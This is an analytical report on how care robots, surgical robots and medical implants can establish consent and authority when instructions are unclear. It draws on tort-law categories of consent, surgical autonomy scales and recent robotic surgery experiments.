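# Consent and authority for machines that act on people and property when instructions are unclear

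## What must be settled before a machine acts on a person or their property

Some machines touch, treat, lift or restrain people, or handle their belongings, without a human directing each step. Care robots, surgical robots and implanted medical devices all do this to some degree. Usually someone has told the machine what to do, and the person affected has agreed to it. Sometimes neither the instruction nor the consent is clear, and the machine must still do something, even if it only stands still. The rules for that situation come partly from the law of consent and emergencies, partly from the ethics of presuming what someone would have wanted, and partly from engineering, which covers how a machine recognises a command, asks about it, waits or stops safely.

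### The care-robot case

In a hypothetical case, five adults live in a house where each has a private room and all share a kitchen. The care company that runs the house keeps a wheeled robot with two arms there. The robot can see, hear and speak. It can ring the emergency services, unlock the front door and call a remote operator at the company, who may take a few minutes to answer. It can also roll an adult onto her side and press on a chest hard enough for resuscitation.

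One afternoon the robot enters the kitchen and finds a resident on the floor. She does not move or answer to her name, and from where it stands the robot cannot tell whether she is breathing. Her handbag lies next to her and might contain a medical card. A person stands in the garden doorway and says, "Don't touch her." The person's face and voice match nobody on file. Nobody else is home.

When the resident moved in, she signed an agreement that lets the robot fetch things for her and steady her when she walks, but it does not mention emergencies. The company's files name nobody who may decide for her. They also contain no statement of treatments she refuses, but she could easily have written one and left it in a drawer.

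The speaker could be her daughter, another resident's guest, an off-duty nurse, or whoever knocked her down. What the speaker means is just as unclear. Perhaps she has refused resuscitation and the speaker knows it, or she has hurt her neck, or a live cable runs underneath her, or the speaker just doesn't want a machine handling her.

### Consent, authority and meaning

"May the robot touch her?" looks like one question, but it bundles together at least three:

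- Has the affected person (the one whose body or property the machine would act on) consented?
- Does the speaker have authority, meaning standing to instruct the machine?
- What did the speaker mean?

Consent, authority and clear instructions can each be missing when the other two are present. Suppose the robot also washes and trims hair, and the company lets it take orders only from residents and staff. An old man tells his visiting grandson that he'd like his hair washed, and the grandson passes this on to the robot. The man has consented and the instruction is clear, but the grandson has no authority to give it. The next day a nurse on shift gives the same order while the man shakes his head. The order is clear and the nurse has authority, but the man doesn't consent. On the third day the man himself tells the robot, "just do the usual". He consents and has authority, but his instruction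 is unclear because the robot has washed his hair about as often as it has trimmed it.

This matters for design because a fix for one question tends to look like a fix for all of them. Better face recognition would help identify who is standing in the garden doorway, but it would reveal nothing about what the resident wants and little about what the words meant.

Even when the speaker's identity is certain, the speaker may have authority over the robot but not over a resident's medical care, or the reverse. Someone who manages the house for the company can command the robot but has no right to refuse treatment on a resident's behalf. A daughter with legal power over her mother's care may be entitled to refuse treatment for her, but she is not on the list of people whose commands the robot accepts.

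### Who decides when the person cannot

Consent only counts if the person giving it has capacity, which is the ability to understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A person with dementia may be able to refuse a bath but unable to decide about heart surgery, and may decide better in the morning than at night. An unconscious person has no capacity for any decision until she wakes up.

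When a person lacks capacity, the two main places to look for an answer are an advance directive and a substitute decision-maker. An advance directive is the person's earlier statement of which treatments she accepts or refuses if she later cannot decide. A substitute decision-maker is someone the law entitles to decide for her, either a person she appointed or a guardian whom a court appointed. Some legal systems also give this role to close relatives automatically and others do not, so a daughter may have no authority to decide for her mother. Consent can also take different forms, from an explicit yes to a presumption about someone nobody asked, which complicates the question further.

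The important part of the machine is the controller, the software that takes in camera images, speech and stored records and chooses the machine's physical movements. (Data-protection law uses the word differently, for an organisation that decides how to use personal data.) A controller cannot distinguish a genuine power of attorney from a forged one unless a designer has built in a way to check, and it cannot use a directive that nobody has uploaded. So part of what looks like the robot's decision in the kitchen was made months earlier, when the company decided which records to collect.

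### Standing still is also a choice

It is often sensible for an industrial robot arm to stop whenever it is unsure, because its movement is the main danger. In the kitchen, the danger was there before the robot arrived, and stopping does not remove it. If the resident's heart has stopped, she will suffer brain damage within minutes while the robot waits for a clear instruction.

Acting can also harm her. Rolling her over could worsen a spinal injury. Chest compressions can break ribs, and if she has validly refused resuscitation, they also override a decision that was hers to make. Opening her handbag intrudes on her property, though this is much less serious.

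Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the common law broadly reflects this view. Touching someone without consent is a wrong in itself, except when urgent action is needed to protect life or health, while a stranger usually has no general duty to rescue. On this view, a robot that doesn't act at least doesn't wrong anyone.

The argument is weaker for a care robot than for a passer-by. The company put the robot in the house to look after people, and the residents may have come to rely on it, such as by doing without a night carer. A company that takes on a person's care can acquire duties that a stranger lacks. Harm from acting is also easier to notice than harm from failing to act. A robot that breaks someone's ribs will prompt a complaint, but if it stands by while someone dies, everyone may attribute the death to her heart. A company that counts only the harm its robots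 cause by acting will keep making them more passive, and its safety figures will look better each time.

The robot also has options between full resuscitation and doing nothing. It can call an ambulance, unlock the door and ask the speaker "why?" without touching anyone.

### Where machines already act without step-by-step direction

Surgery already has machines that alter human tissue on their own, and a vocabulary for describing their independence. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, lists three cases. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Orthopaedic robots mill bone to fit an implant once the surgeon has approved the plan. Radiosurgery systems deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Outside the operating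 theatre, an implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without anyone approving the shock.

In all of these cases, people normally settle consent and authority before the machine starts. The patient has agreed to a specific procedure and a named clinician has approved it. The machine does only the moving, cutting or firing on its own.

The usual way to describe such differences is a scale of autonomy. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels, borrowing the idea from self-driving cars:

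| Level | What the robot does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | Tele-operated surgical robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or constrains movement | Keeps continuous control | Software limits on where an instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task | Starts the task, monitors, intervenes | Suturing along a line the surgeon has indicated |
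| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task | Picks or approves a strategy | Powered leg prosthesis that adjusts when the wearer wants to move |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | "Robotic resident" under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None: "science fiction" in 2017 |

At levels 1 to 4, they wrote, the treating physician still has significant control. They also saw a regulatory problem at the top of the scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the profession, but a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be practising medicine. They raised the possibility of certifying the machine as a device and then licensing it, as the profession licenses human surgeons.

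Later writers use the level numbers differently. Yang and colleagues put a tele-operated robot at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* puts the same kind of machine at level 1. It also puts laser eye surgery at level 4, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 definitions. A laser that executes the surgeon's own parameters isn't making medical decisions, so it looks more like level 2.

The same confusion affects the statistics. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the robots cleared from 2015 to 2023, using a scale called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, which uses the scale of that name, puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* says that most commercial systems are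 at level 0. Much of the difference probably comes from where each scale puts tele-operation. On either count, the surgeon operates in most cases.

None of these scales fits the kitchen case very well. They measure how much of the deciding a human does, and every level below 5 is defined on the assumption that a suitable human is there to do it. The care robot has a remote operator who hasn't answered yet. Rolling the resident onto her side is physically far easier than surgery, but if the robot does it before the operator answers, no human will have chosen or approved it. Yang and colleagues themselves made the related point that level 3 can mean very different things for a home-assistive robot and a surgical one.

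### The SRT-H experiment

The best-known demonstration of surgical autonomy is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. *SRT-H* reports a system that worked on eight pig gallbladders *ex vivo* (outside the body), with a 100% success rate. It had not encountered any of the eight in training. The team focused on the clipping and cutting portions of the operation (*SRT-H* project page, 2025), so these were not complete gallbladder removals.

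*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the system's two models, both trained on about 17 hours of recordings of humans operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. Every three seconds, a planning model takes in the five latest endoscope images and produces the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces a correction, such as an instruction to move one arm to the right, and a flag that determines which of the two sentences to pass on. The second model turns the chosen sentence into roughly two seconds of arm movement. The system completed all 17 steps of the clipping and cutting on all eight organs.

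According to the published abstract, the system operated "fully autonomously without human intervention". That is a fair description of its decisions and movements, but the robot paused for people to load new clips and swap tools. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. Its wrist cameras were too bulky to fit through keyhole surgery ports, according to ZME Science. The robot was also tested on dead tissue, which does not bleed or breathe.

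Eight organs is also a small sample. A system that failed on three organs in ten would still produce eight straight successes about one time in seventeen. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can carry out a long sequence of surgical steps and recover from its own mistakes, but weak evidence of how often one would fail on patients.

Because the planner and the arm communicate in plain language, a human can correct the robot by speaking to it. The team treats this as a safety advantage, and it probably is one in a laboratory, where everyone in the room belongs to the team. But in an operating theatre, where several people are talking, or in the kitchen of a shared house, where anyone might walk in, the robot could take instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

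### How things stood in late 2026

In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) reported in September that surgeons still controlled operations on patients and that SRT-H was still preclinical. Autonomous robotic surgery "remains largely confined to academic research", according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours.

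Research had moved on to live animals, though. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a system on recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments, then had it try to remove the appendix from four live rabbits. It succeeded in three. The surgeon had to tell it which phase of the operation it was in, because the phase-recognition software failed with the endoscope used that day. The electric cutting tool fired only after a request had passed five checks, including an interlock controlled by the operator. The team explicitly does not claim full autonomy. The humanoid robot in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) was less independent, because a surgeon at a console controlled it through two gallbladder operations on animals.

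NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* retells a company founder's account of a case from October 2026. Gabriel Ocana-Santero of Exin Therapeutics connected an AI agent to a motorised surgical rig. The agent picked one of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy, worked out where in the brain to inject it, and controlled the injection. During the work, the rig's safety checks blocked a movement to 34 mm on an axis that only reaches 30 mm. The agent would not retry, even after the team reset the reference point and asked again. The operator had authority and the request was clear, but the software still withheld the movement. The refusal seems to have been right, because manual movements during an earlier pause had left the rig's actual position different from its recorded one.

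A human surgeon had opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step while holding a switch that could cut power to the motors. The team had also tried other AI models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, which completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but declined the live procedure because an interruption halfway through could leave the animal with a needle in its brain.

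## Which form of consent the action needs

Patients normally sign a consent form before a surgical robot operates on them, but much of the touching in a care home happens without one. A resident holds out her arm for a sleeve, or falls asleep in a chair and someone puts a blanket over her, and nobody thinks anyone has wronged her. Lawyers' explanations of why these acts don't wrong her are more useful to a robot designer than an instruction to "get consent".

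Tort law lets people sue over wrongs done to them. Deliberately touching someone in a harmful or offensive way is battery, and deliberately confining someone is false imprisonment. Consent defeats both claims. In the United States, the Third Restatement of Torts classifies consent in detail. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They don't bind courts, but courts often follow them. The volume on battery and related torts became available in April 2026, according to the institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026).

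A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* lists four grounds, any one of which defeats a claim: actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent and, in emergencies, the emergency doctrine. Nobody can sue a robot, so a court would presumably apply these tests to the company behind it. Where a test depends on what the actor reasonably believed, the court would need a substitute, such as what a sensible person would have concluded from the robot's sensor data.

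### Actual consent, express or inferred

Kenneth Simons, the Restatement's chief drafter, calls actual consent the "gold standard" in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* and defines it as willingness to permit what would otherwise be a wrong. In one of his hypothetical cases, A invites a bore to dinner out of duty, hoping he will decline, but he comes. The bore isn't trespassing, because A let him in, and reluctance doesn't cancel A's consent unless somebody applied illegitimate pressure.

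Consent is express when the person states it in speech or writing, as when a patient signs a form agreeing to an operation. It is inferred when the person's conduct shows it. Someone who comes in for an annual physical, for example, has agreed to the usual examination without saying so.

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) brought these legal categories into research on human-robot interaction, often using waiters as examples. A customer who says "You may take my plate" gives express consent. A customer who pushes her plate away and leans back as the waiter approaches has probably given inferred consent, but a robot waiter must also detect if she then grabs her fork again. What a gesture consents to depends on context. If the head waiter at an expensive restaurant steps up to a guest and says "May I?", and the guest extends his arms, the guest has agreed to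 have his coat taken but not to be patted down. At an airport, the same gesture might be consent to a pat-down.

A resident who tells the care robot "wash my hair, please" gives express consent. If she instead sits down at the basin and tips her head back while the robot runs the water, the robot can infer her consent to the same wash.

### Scope, conditions and withdrawal

Under the American Law Institute's *Torts*, actual consent extends to conduct "not substantially different in nature" from what the person was willing to permit. The resident on the kitchen floor had agreed to let the robot steady her when she walks. That consent also covers catching her elbow on the stairs, which is the same kind of contact. It probably doesn't cover lifting her off the floor, and it certainly doesn't cover chest compressions.

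People also attach conditions to their consent or put off deciding. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a waiter about to refill a wine glass. "No" refuses consent, or revokes it if the customer had agreed earlier. "Not yet" only withholds it, so the waiter should come back later. "Only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec" gives consent on a condition that very few bottles meet. A controller that stores consent only as yes or no cannot represent the last two answers.

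A person can withdraw consent at any time, even while a machine is holding her. Suppose a resident says "stop" when a robot has lifted her halfway out of bed. The robot no longer has permission to keep lifting, but letting go would drop her. It is sensible to assume that she has withdrawn consent to the lift but still wants to be lowered gently.

People can also consent to more when they can easily stop what is being done to them. Simons imagines a haunted house where customers pay for staff to tie them up, slap them and lock them in a coffin. He thinks the operator would probably not be liable, because the waiver describes everything and customers can end it at any moment with a safe word. A reliable stop command can likewise let people consent to more from a robot, provided that they can use it. Someone who has lost her speech after a stroke needs a button or a gesture instead of a spoken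 command.

Agreement doesn't count as consent if the person lacks capacity, agrees under duress, or makes a substantial mistake that the other party knew about or caused. If a resident agrees to a bath because she thinks a nurse is steering the robot remotely, and the company knows she thinks this, her agreement may not count.

### Apparent consent and O'Brien v. Cunard

Apparent consent exists when a person was not willing but the actor honestly and reasonably believed she was. The classic case is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, decided in Massachusetts in 1891. In Simons's adaptation, passengers leaving a ship learn that they need a vaccination to enter the United States. One of them tells a friend that she doesn't want it. She then stands in the queue and holds out her arm, and the ship's nurse vaccinates her. The nurse isn't liable for battery, because holding out an arm in a vaccination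 queue looks like agreement.

Simons distinguishes apparent consent from inferred actual consent by imagining that the passenger is later given a truth serum and asked whether she was willing. If she says yes, she actually consented. If she says no, the nurse can rely only on the appearance of consent. Simons thinks the passenger has still been wronged in that case, but that the nurse should not have to pay for it.

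A belief that someone consents has to be reasonable as well as honest. A man who keeps kissing his date despite her clear protests is liable even if he sincerely thinks she doesn't mean them. Much the same applies to a robot whose software rates a resident's "no" as probably insincere, even if the software's confidence is high.

Some courts accept only the person's own words or conduct as evidence. Most courts that have considered the point also allow custom and other people's behaviour, and Simons agrees with them. In another of his cases, a woman at a dark party hugs a stranger who has the same green dress, height and hair colour as her wife. She isn't liable if the mistake was reasonable, though Simons notes that the test includes a duty to take reasonable steps to find out. A care robot could make the same kind of mistake by confusing one resident with another who had asked for help with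 her cardigan. Whether that was reasonable would depend on how often its face recognition fails and how easily it could have asked her name.

The passenger's remark to her friend didn't matter because the nurse never heard it. A machine that picks up more of what people say can rely less on appearances. For example, a care robot with good microphones may well have picked up a resident saying in the corridor that she doesn't want a flu jab. If that remark is in its records, the company will struggle to argue that her outstretched arm was all it had to go on.

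### Presumed consent outside emergencies

Sometimes the actor knows that the person hasn't agreed, because she is asleep or facing the other way. The 2017 draft of the Restatement lets him go ahead if he has "no reason to believe" that she would have refused if she'd had the chance, and if he is justified in acting without her actual consent.

In Simons's gentlest example, a camper sees an acquaintance shivering in his sleep by a dying fire and lays a sleeping bag over him. The equivalent for a robot is laying a blanket over a resident dozing in an armchair, or tapping her on the shoulder because her taxi has arrived.

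Requiring justification prevents much abuse. Without it, a nurse could treat patients based on what most patients want, even when asking would take ten seconds. A robot trained on thousands of residents would be very good at guessing this way, but under the law it should still ask. Simons counts a minor contact as justified if it benefits the person touched, and a customary contact as justified if it benefits the actor. The justification is stronger if the person touched can easily object.

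Custom gives robots only a weak basis for presuming consent. People know roughly what a friend may do to them while they sleep, but there is hardly any settled custom about what a two-armed machine may do, and Sarathy and colleagues point out that expectations also differ between cultures. They leave open whether robots should presume consent at all, and ask whether presumed consent should be limited to a few specifically designed behaviours, which seems the right limit for now.

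The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, set a stricter standard. He required overwhelming evidence that the person would agree, no time to ask, and a serious loss to avert. Putting a blanket on a mildly chilly resident fails the last condition. Simons's standard fits everyday life better, but Feinberg's is safer to adopt when the contact is more than trivial.

In the kitchen, presumed consent probably covers tapping the resident's shoulder to see if she responds. The stranger's "Don't touch her" weakens the case even for that, because it might be a reason to believe she would refuse. Presumed consent doesn't cover chest compressions, which are far more than minor contact.

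### Why the drafters avoid "implied" and "constructive" consent

Courts often use the phrase "implied consent", which the Restatement's drafters would like them to stop using. Judges have applied it to a patient who offers her arm, a reasonable mistake about willingness, emergency treatment of an unconscious person, and cases where the person actually said no. These situations have different tests. If a robot's log records "implied consent", nobody can tell whether the machine saw a nod or just assumed one. *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right?* (Geisinger, 2021) reports that many cases still use the old vocabulary, so designers will keep encountering it.

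"Constructive consent", or consent implied in law, is worse. It is the label for ruling that someone consented even though she objected. The 2017 draft had a separate section on it, limited to trivial intrusions that a reasonable person would accept and whose social benefits substantially outweighed them. In the standard example, a man boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him. Another passenger who brushes past him on the way to the back isn't liable.

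By 2019 the drafters had removed the category. They still think the second passenger should win, but they would rather say openly that some minor contacts are socially justified whether or not anyone consents. Separate defences, such as self-defence and necessity, cover more serious cases. Simons defended the category in his earlier paper, though with visible discomfort. According to LexBlog (2026), he argues in his newest article that it "should be jettisoned entirely".

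Sarathy and colleagues keep this category in their account for robots, largely because they draw on Simons's earlier work. Their example is a police officer who makes a driver wait at an accident scene even though the driver demands to turn round. They call the category controversial and warn that it erodes personal autonomy.

The bus passenger wins under either approach, but a robot designer has reason to prefer the later drafts. If "constructive consent" is one of the values the controller can assign, the software can use it to override a resident's objection. Without that category, the designer has to name the specific rule that permits the contact and build in its limits. The minor-contact rule might allow a delivery robot in a packed hospital lift to get past an objecting passenger, but the robot should not record that she agreed.

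### State of mind or communication?

So far this report has treated consent as willingness, which is a mental state. Philosophers in the mental-state camp, including Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, accept this view. Those in the behavioural camp, including Joseph Raz and David Owens, hold that a person must also communicate her willingness, though some, such as Victor Tadros, require only an attempt to communicate it.

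Simons reads American tort law as taking the mental-state view, though he found no case that discusses the point directly. He tests this view with an escape artist who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. A jealous magician who hasn't heard the announcement punches him then and there. On the mental-state view, the punch isn't battery, even though the magician intended it to be.

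Some argue that consent must be communicated because it resembles promising, while others argue that it need not be because it resembles abandoning property. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, objects that both arguments are circular. He starts instead from the purpose of consent, which is to let people control how others may treat them. This counts against requiring the other party to understand the message, because a person's permission would then fail whenever a spam filter caught her email.

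Renzo takes a middle position, on which full consent requires the consenting person to have the right state of mind and the actor to be sensitive to it. If the actor is indifferent and the other person just happens to have that state of mind, the consent is "defective" and the actor should still offer something, such as an apology or an explanation.

A machine can observe only signals of consent, such as words, gestures, posture or a stored form. On the mental-state view, these signals are evidence of consent, and the machine can misread them. On the behavioural view, the signal is part of the consent itself, but the person must also have the required state of mind, so a nod they didn't mean isn't enough. A robot therefore can't completely verify consent on either view. Apparent consent solves much of this problem by protecting actions based on a reasonable misreading.

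The mental-state and behavioural views differ when a robot acts without any good signal and the person turns out not to mind. Suppose a robot guesses that a resident wants her hair washed and washes it, and she had been hoping for a wash. The mental-state view gives her no claim for battery, but the behavioural view requires a message that she never sent. Renzo's answer is the most useful one for a care company, because a company that judges its robots only by complaints would count every lucky guess as a success, and the robots would learn to guess. Simons raises a similar worry about medicine. The Second Restatement treats a patient's unspoken wish to have his tonsils out as consent to their removal during a nose operation, which Simons finds troubling because it gives doctors less reason to ask.

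The Restatement takes no position on whether the injured person must prove that she didn't consent or the defendant must prove that she did. Geisinger argues for putting the burden on the defendant, because otherwise other people may touch her unless she can prove that she refused. His rule looks particularly fair for robots, since the company holds the recordings and the resident may remember very little.

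### Consent is not the same as informed consent

Informed consent is the narrower, mostly medical idea that a patient must know the material risks of a treatment before she agrees to it. *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) criticizes robotics research for using the two terms interchangeably and concentrating on privacy of information, although robots also intrude on physical privacy. The confusion matters in practice because a resident who ticks a box about camera footage hasn't agreed to be lifted. And if she clearly says "yes, take my arm," her consent should count even if nobody explained the robot's navigation software to her.

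The chapter goes further, arguing that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or impossible to obtain because people can't understand what such a machine intends or can do. This argument is persuasive for blanket agreement to whatever the robot decides to do, but much less so for a specific request like "I'm going to put your left arm in this sleeve, all right?", where the resident understands everything that matters.

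### Rooms, belongings and visitors

The scope note to the American Law Institute's *Torts* limits the new volume to wrongs against persons, so older rules cover entry to land and interference with belongings. Entering someone's land without permission is generally a trespass even if the intruder damages nothing. Handling someone's belongings is usually a tort only if it causes some harm or really deprives the owner of them. If a robot moves a handbag by a metre, a lawsuit is unlikely, but the bag's owner may still object.

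Willingness counts as consent here too. In an example from the Second Restatement, a man tells one neighbour that all his neighbours may use his swimming pool. Another neighbour swims in it without knowing he said this. A court may find that the owner had consented to the swim.

The person who possesses a place, who isn't always its owner, has the right to admit people to it. A landlord who has let a room generally can't invite others into it, and the same should apply to a landlord's robot. In the shared house, the company can send the robot into the kitchen, but a resident with a tenancy decides who enters her bedroom. If she only has a licence to live there, the company may keep more legal control, but it should still make the robot knock.

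Ownership only partly determines what consent a machine needs to handle someone's belongings. Sarathy and colleagues describe a hospital janitor who throws out a patient's empty takeaway boxes and some of the patient's greeting cards. Clearing rubbish is his job, so he needs no special permission for the boxes, but he does for the cards, which were there to cheer the patient up. A cleaning robot would have to tell the difference from how people use things. When it can't, it can leave the item where it is, since a box left on the table does little harm.

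Sarathy and colleagues also raise the problem of visitors. A robot vacuum cleaner may get in their way, film them or overhear their conversations, and only the owner agreed to have it there. The owner's permission lets the robot be in the room, and a visitor who dislikes that can ask the owner to switch it off or can leave. That permission doesn't let the robot touch the visitor or go through her coat pockets, because neither her body nor her coat belongs to the owner. In *Hernandez v. K-Mart*, a 1986 Florida case that Geisinger cites, the court held that even a woman's son could not consent on her behalf, because she was capable of deciding and had not authorised him.

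A visitor who sees the robot and walks in anyway has perhaps accepted that it will roll past her, but she hasn't agreed to let it take her arm, even if every resident in the house has.

### Matching actions to forms of consent

The table applies these tests to a care robot. Where two forms could apply, it gives the one that a designer should aim for.

| Robot action | Consent it needs | What would rule it out |
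|---|---|---|
| Washing a resident's hair | Express actual consent to a wash | "Stop", or a shake of the head |
| Guiding an arm into a sleeve that she holds out for | Inferred actual consent | She pulls the arm back |
| Giving a flu jab | Express actual consent; apparent consent protects a reasonable mistake | Any known sign of unwillingness, including an overheard one |
| Laying a blanket over a sleeping resident, or tapping her shoulder | Presumed consent | A known dislike of such contact |
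| Brushing past an objecting person in a packed lift | None; only the rule on minor justified contacts could permit it | Room to wait or go round |
| Entering a private bedroom | Actual consent of the occupant | Permission only from the company or another resident |
| Taking a visitor's coat | The visitor's own actual consent, express or inferred | Permission only from her host |
| Moving an absent visitor's bag out of a walkway | Presumed consent, for a short and careful move | The visitor is close enough to ask |
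| Opening an unresponsive resident's handbag to find a medical card | Her earlier actual consent; otherwise an emergency rule | Permission only to fetch the bag |
| Chest compressions on an unresponsive resident | Her earlier actual consent, or that of a substitute decision-maker; otherwise the emergency exception | A valid refusal of resuscitation |

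## Obtaining permission in advance

A surgical patient consents to an operation before she is anaesthetised, so her surgeon can proceed while she is unable to answer. People can authorise machines in the same way by giving a standing permission, which is consent given in advance to a defined class of machine actions under stated conditions. If the company had asked the resident in the kitchen about emergencies when she moved in, it would know whether she wanted a robot to search her handbag or press on her chest.

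### Devices whose wearers agree beforehand

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it out of a dangerously fast rhythm. When the patient consents to the implant, she also consents to every shock it delivers, which may be years later. She may be awake and able to refuse at the time, but the device has no button that lets her do so. A clinician normally has to reprogram the device to turn the shocks off, although a magnet held over most models suspends them while it stays in place.

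In automated insulin delivery, a sensor just under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The wearer agrees in advance to use the system and to a target glucose range, rather than to each dose. She can switch to manual control or disconnect the pump, unless she is asleep or too confused by low blood sugar to do so.

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, but somebody has to notice the overdose and give the drug, and many people overdose alone. *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant meant to detect the overdose and release the drug. Every ten seconds, its software compares four measures, based on tissue oxygen and movement, with set thresholds. If all four indicate an overdose for 30 seconds, the wearer's phone shows a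 warning. The software waits 60 seconds if she is asleep, because sleep apnoea also lowers oxygen. If she doesn't respond to the warning within ten seconds, the implant releases naloxone and the phone alerts first responders. The team has tested the implant in rodents and pigs.

If the wearer doesn't respond during those ten seconds, the device treats her silence as consent to naloxone. That would be a terrible rule between strangers, but a wearer would have accepted it in advance, and someone who has stopped breathing can't press anything. The rule works less well if there is a false alarm while her phone is in another room, because she may not be able to respond in time. Unneeded naloxone can cause withdrawal in a person who uses opioids, so she should know about false alarms before she agrees. The published evidence on them is limited to one healthy pig that walked around for 24 hours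 without setting off a warning.

Chan, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system*, built a device that sticks to the abdomen. If its motion sensors detect no movement or breathing for 15 seconds, a small motor presses the button on a commercial injector. The wearer can prevent an injection by moving, which restarts the count. The injector worked on all 18 healthy volunteers who held their breath in the main test, though it had failed to deliver a full dose to two earlier volunteers. The team also fitted the sensors to 25 people who were injecting opioids at a supervised facility in Vancouver. It left the injector off because of the risk of withdrawal, and suggested that a later version could prompt the wearer before injecting. In a survey the paper cites, 76% of 97 adults with a history of opioid use said they would wear such a device.

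A public defibrillator can give someone much the same treatment as an implanted one, but without her prior agreement. A bystander sticks the pads to her chest and the machine analyses her heart rhythm. Semi-automatic models then prompt the bystander to press a button, while fully automatic ones give a warning and deliver the shock themselves. The emergency exception justifies the shock, together with a trigger so narrow that the machine should shock only a rhythm that requires it. The care robot is in roughly this position at the moment, except that no bystander has chosen to use it and it can take a much wider range of actions.

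| Device | What the person agreed to | Trigger | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | The implant and all later shocks | Dangerously fast heart rhythm | A clinician; on most models a magnet suspends shocks |
| Automated insulin delivery | Continuous dosing towards a glucose target | Sensor readings | The wearer, if awake and clear-headed |
| Implanted naloxone device | Nothing yet, as only animals have had it | Signs of low oxygen, with little movement | The wearer, within ten seconds of a phone warning |
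| Wearable naloxone injector | A test injection, in healthy volunteers | 15 seconds without movement or breathing | The wearer, by moving |
| Public defibrillator | Nothing | A shockable rhythm, once a bystander attaches the pads | The bystander |

### When doctors must tell a patient that a machine will act

Hospitals already use a lot of automation without mentioning it to patients. Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), which summarises a framework by Michelle Mello and colleagues, gives the example of software that reads electrocardiograms, which affects treatment but is rarely discussed by doctors. The legal test in the framework is whether the information would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. But *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (Pruski, 2024) explains that American states differ, and some ask instead what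 a reasonable physician would disclose. In the United Kingdom, under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

These tests leave hospitals to work out when a machine's involvement is material. Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, propose five criteria, which Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024) reports as follows:

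- how independently the system makes decisions
- how far it departs from established medical practice
- whether it interacts directly with patients
- how much risk it could introduce into their care
- how hard it would be in practice to notify patients or ask for their consent

Rose and Shapiro sort systems into three levels and use a score to determine how much consent each needs. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) explains that, under this framework, a hospital should get full informed consent for autonomous or diagnostic systems that significantly alter clinical standards. The hospital only needs to notify patients about tools that support a clinician who still makes the decision.

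The first four criteria are sensible, and an emergency care robot would rate high on all of them. The fifth seems out of place. If asking is a lot of work, a hospital has a reason to ask efficiently, perhaps by adding a line to an existing form, but the amount of work has little to do with whether the patient would want to know.

Pruski thinks that existing British consent law is adequate for medical machines. Doctors must explain material risks and reasonable alternatives, so using a machine matters legally when it changes the risks. Surgeons don't ask patients to approve each instrument, and patients having a blood test don't expect to hear which analyser the laboratory uses. He doubts that keyhole surgery by a robot would count as a different treatment from the same surgery by a human if both were equally safe. A participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial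 Intelligence*, a focus-group study, made a similar point by asking whether surgeons should need permission to use a particular type of suture.

The weak point in this argument is that patients can care who operates on them even when the risk is the same. Pruski partly accepts this. He says that if a patient with capacity refuses AI because, for instance, she worries about people losing their jobs, doctors must respect that. But patients may never think to ask about AI, so for now he recommends telling them about any substantial AI involvement. He expects this to become unnecessary as the technology becomes ordinary. He also warns that hospitals may eventually be unable to offer care without AI, despite World Health Organization guidance that they shouldn't deny essential services to people who refuse it.

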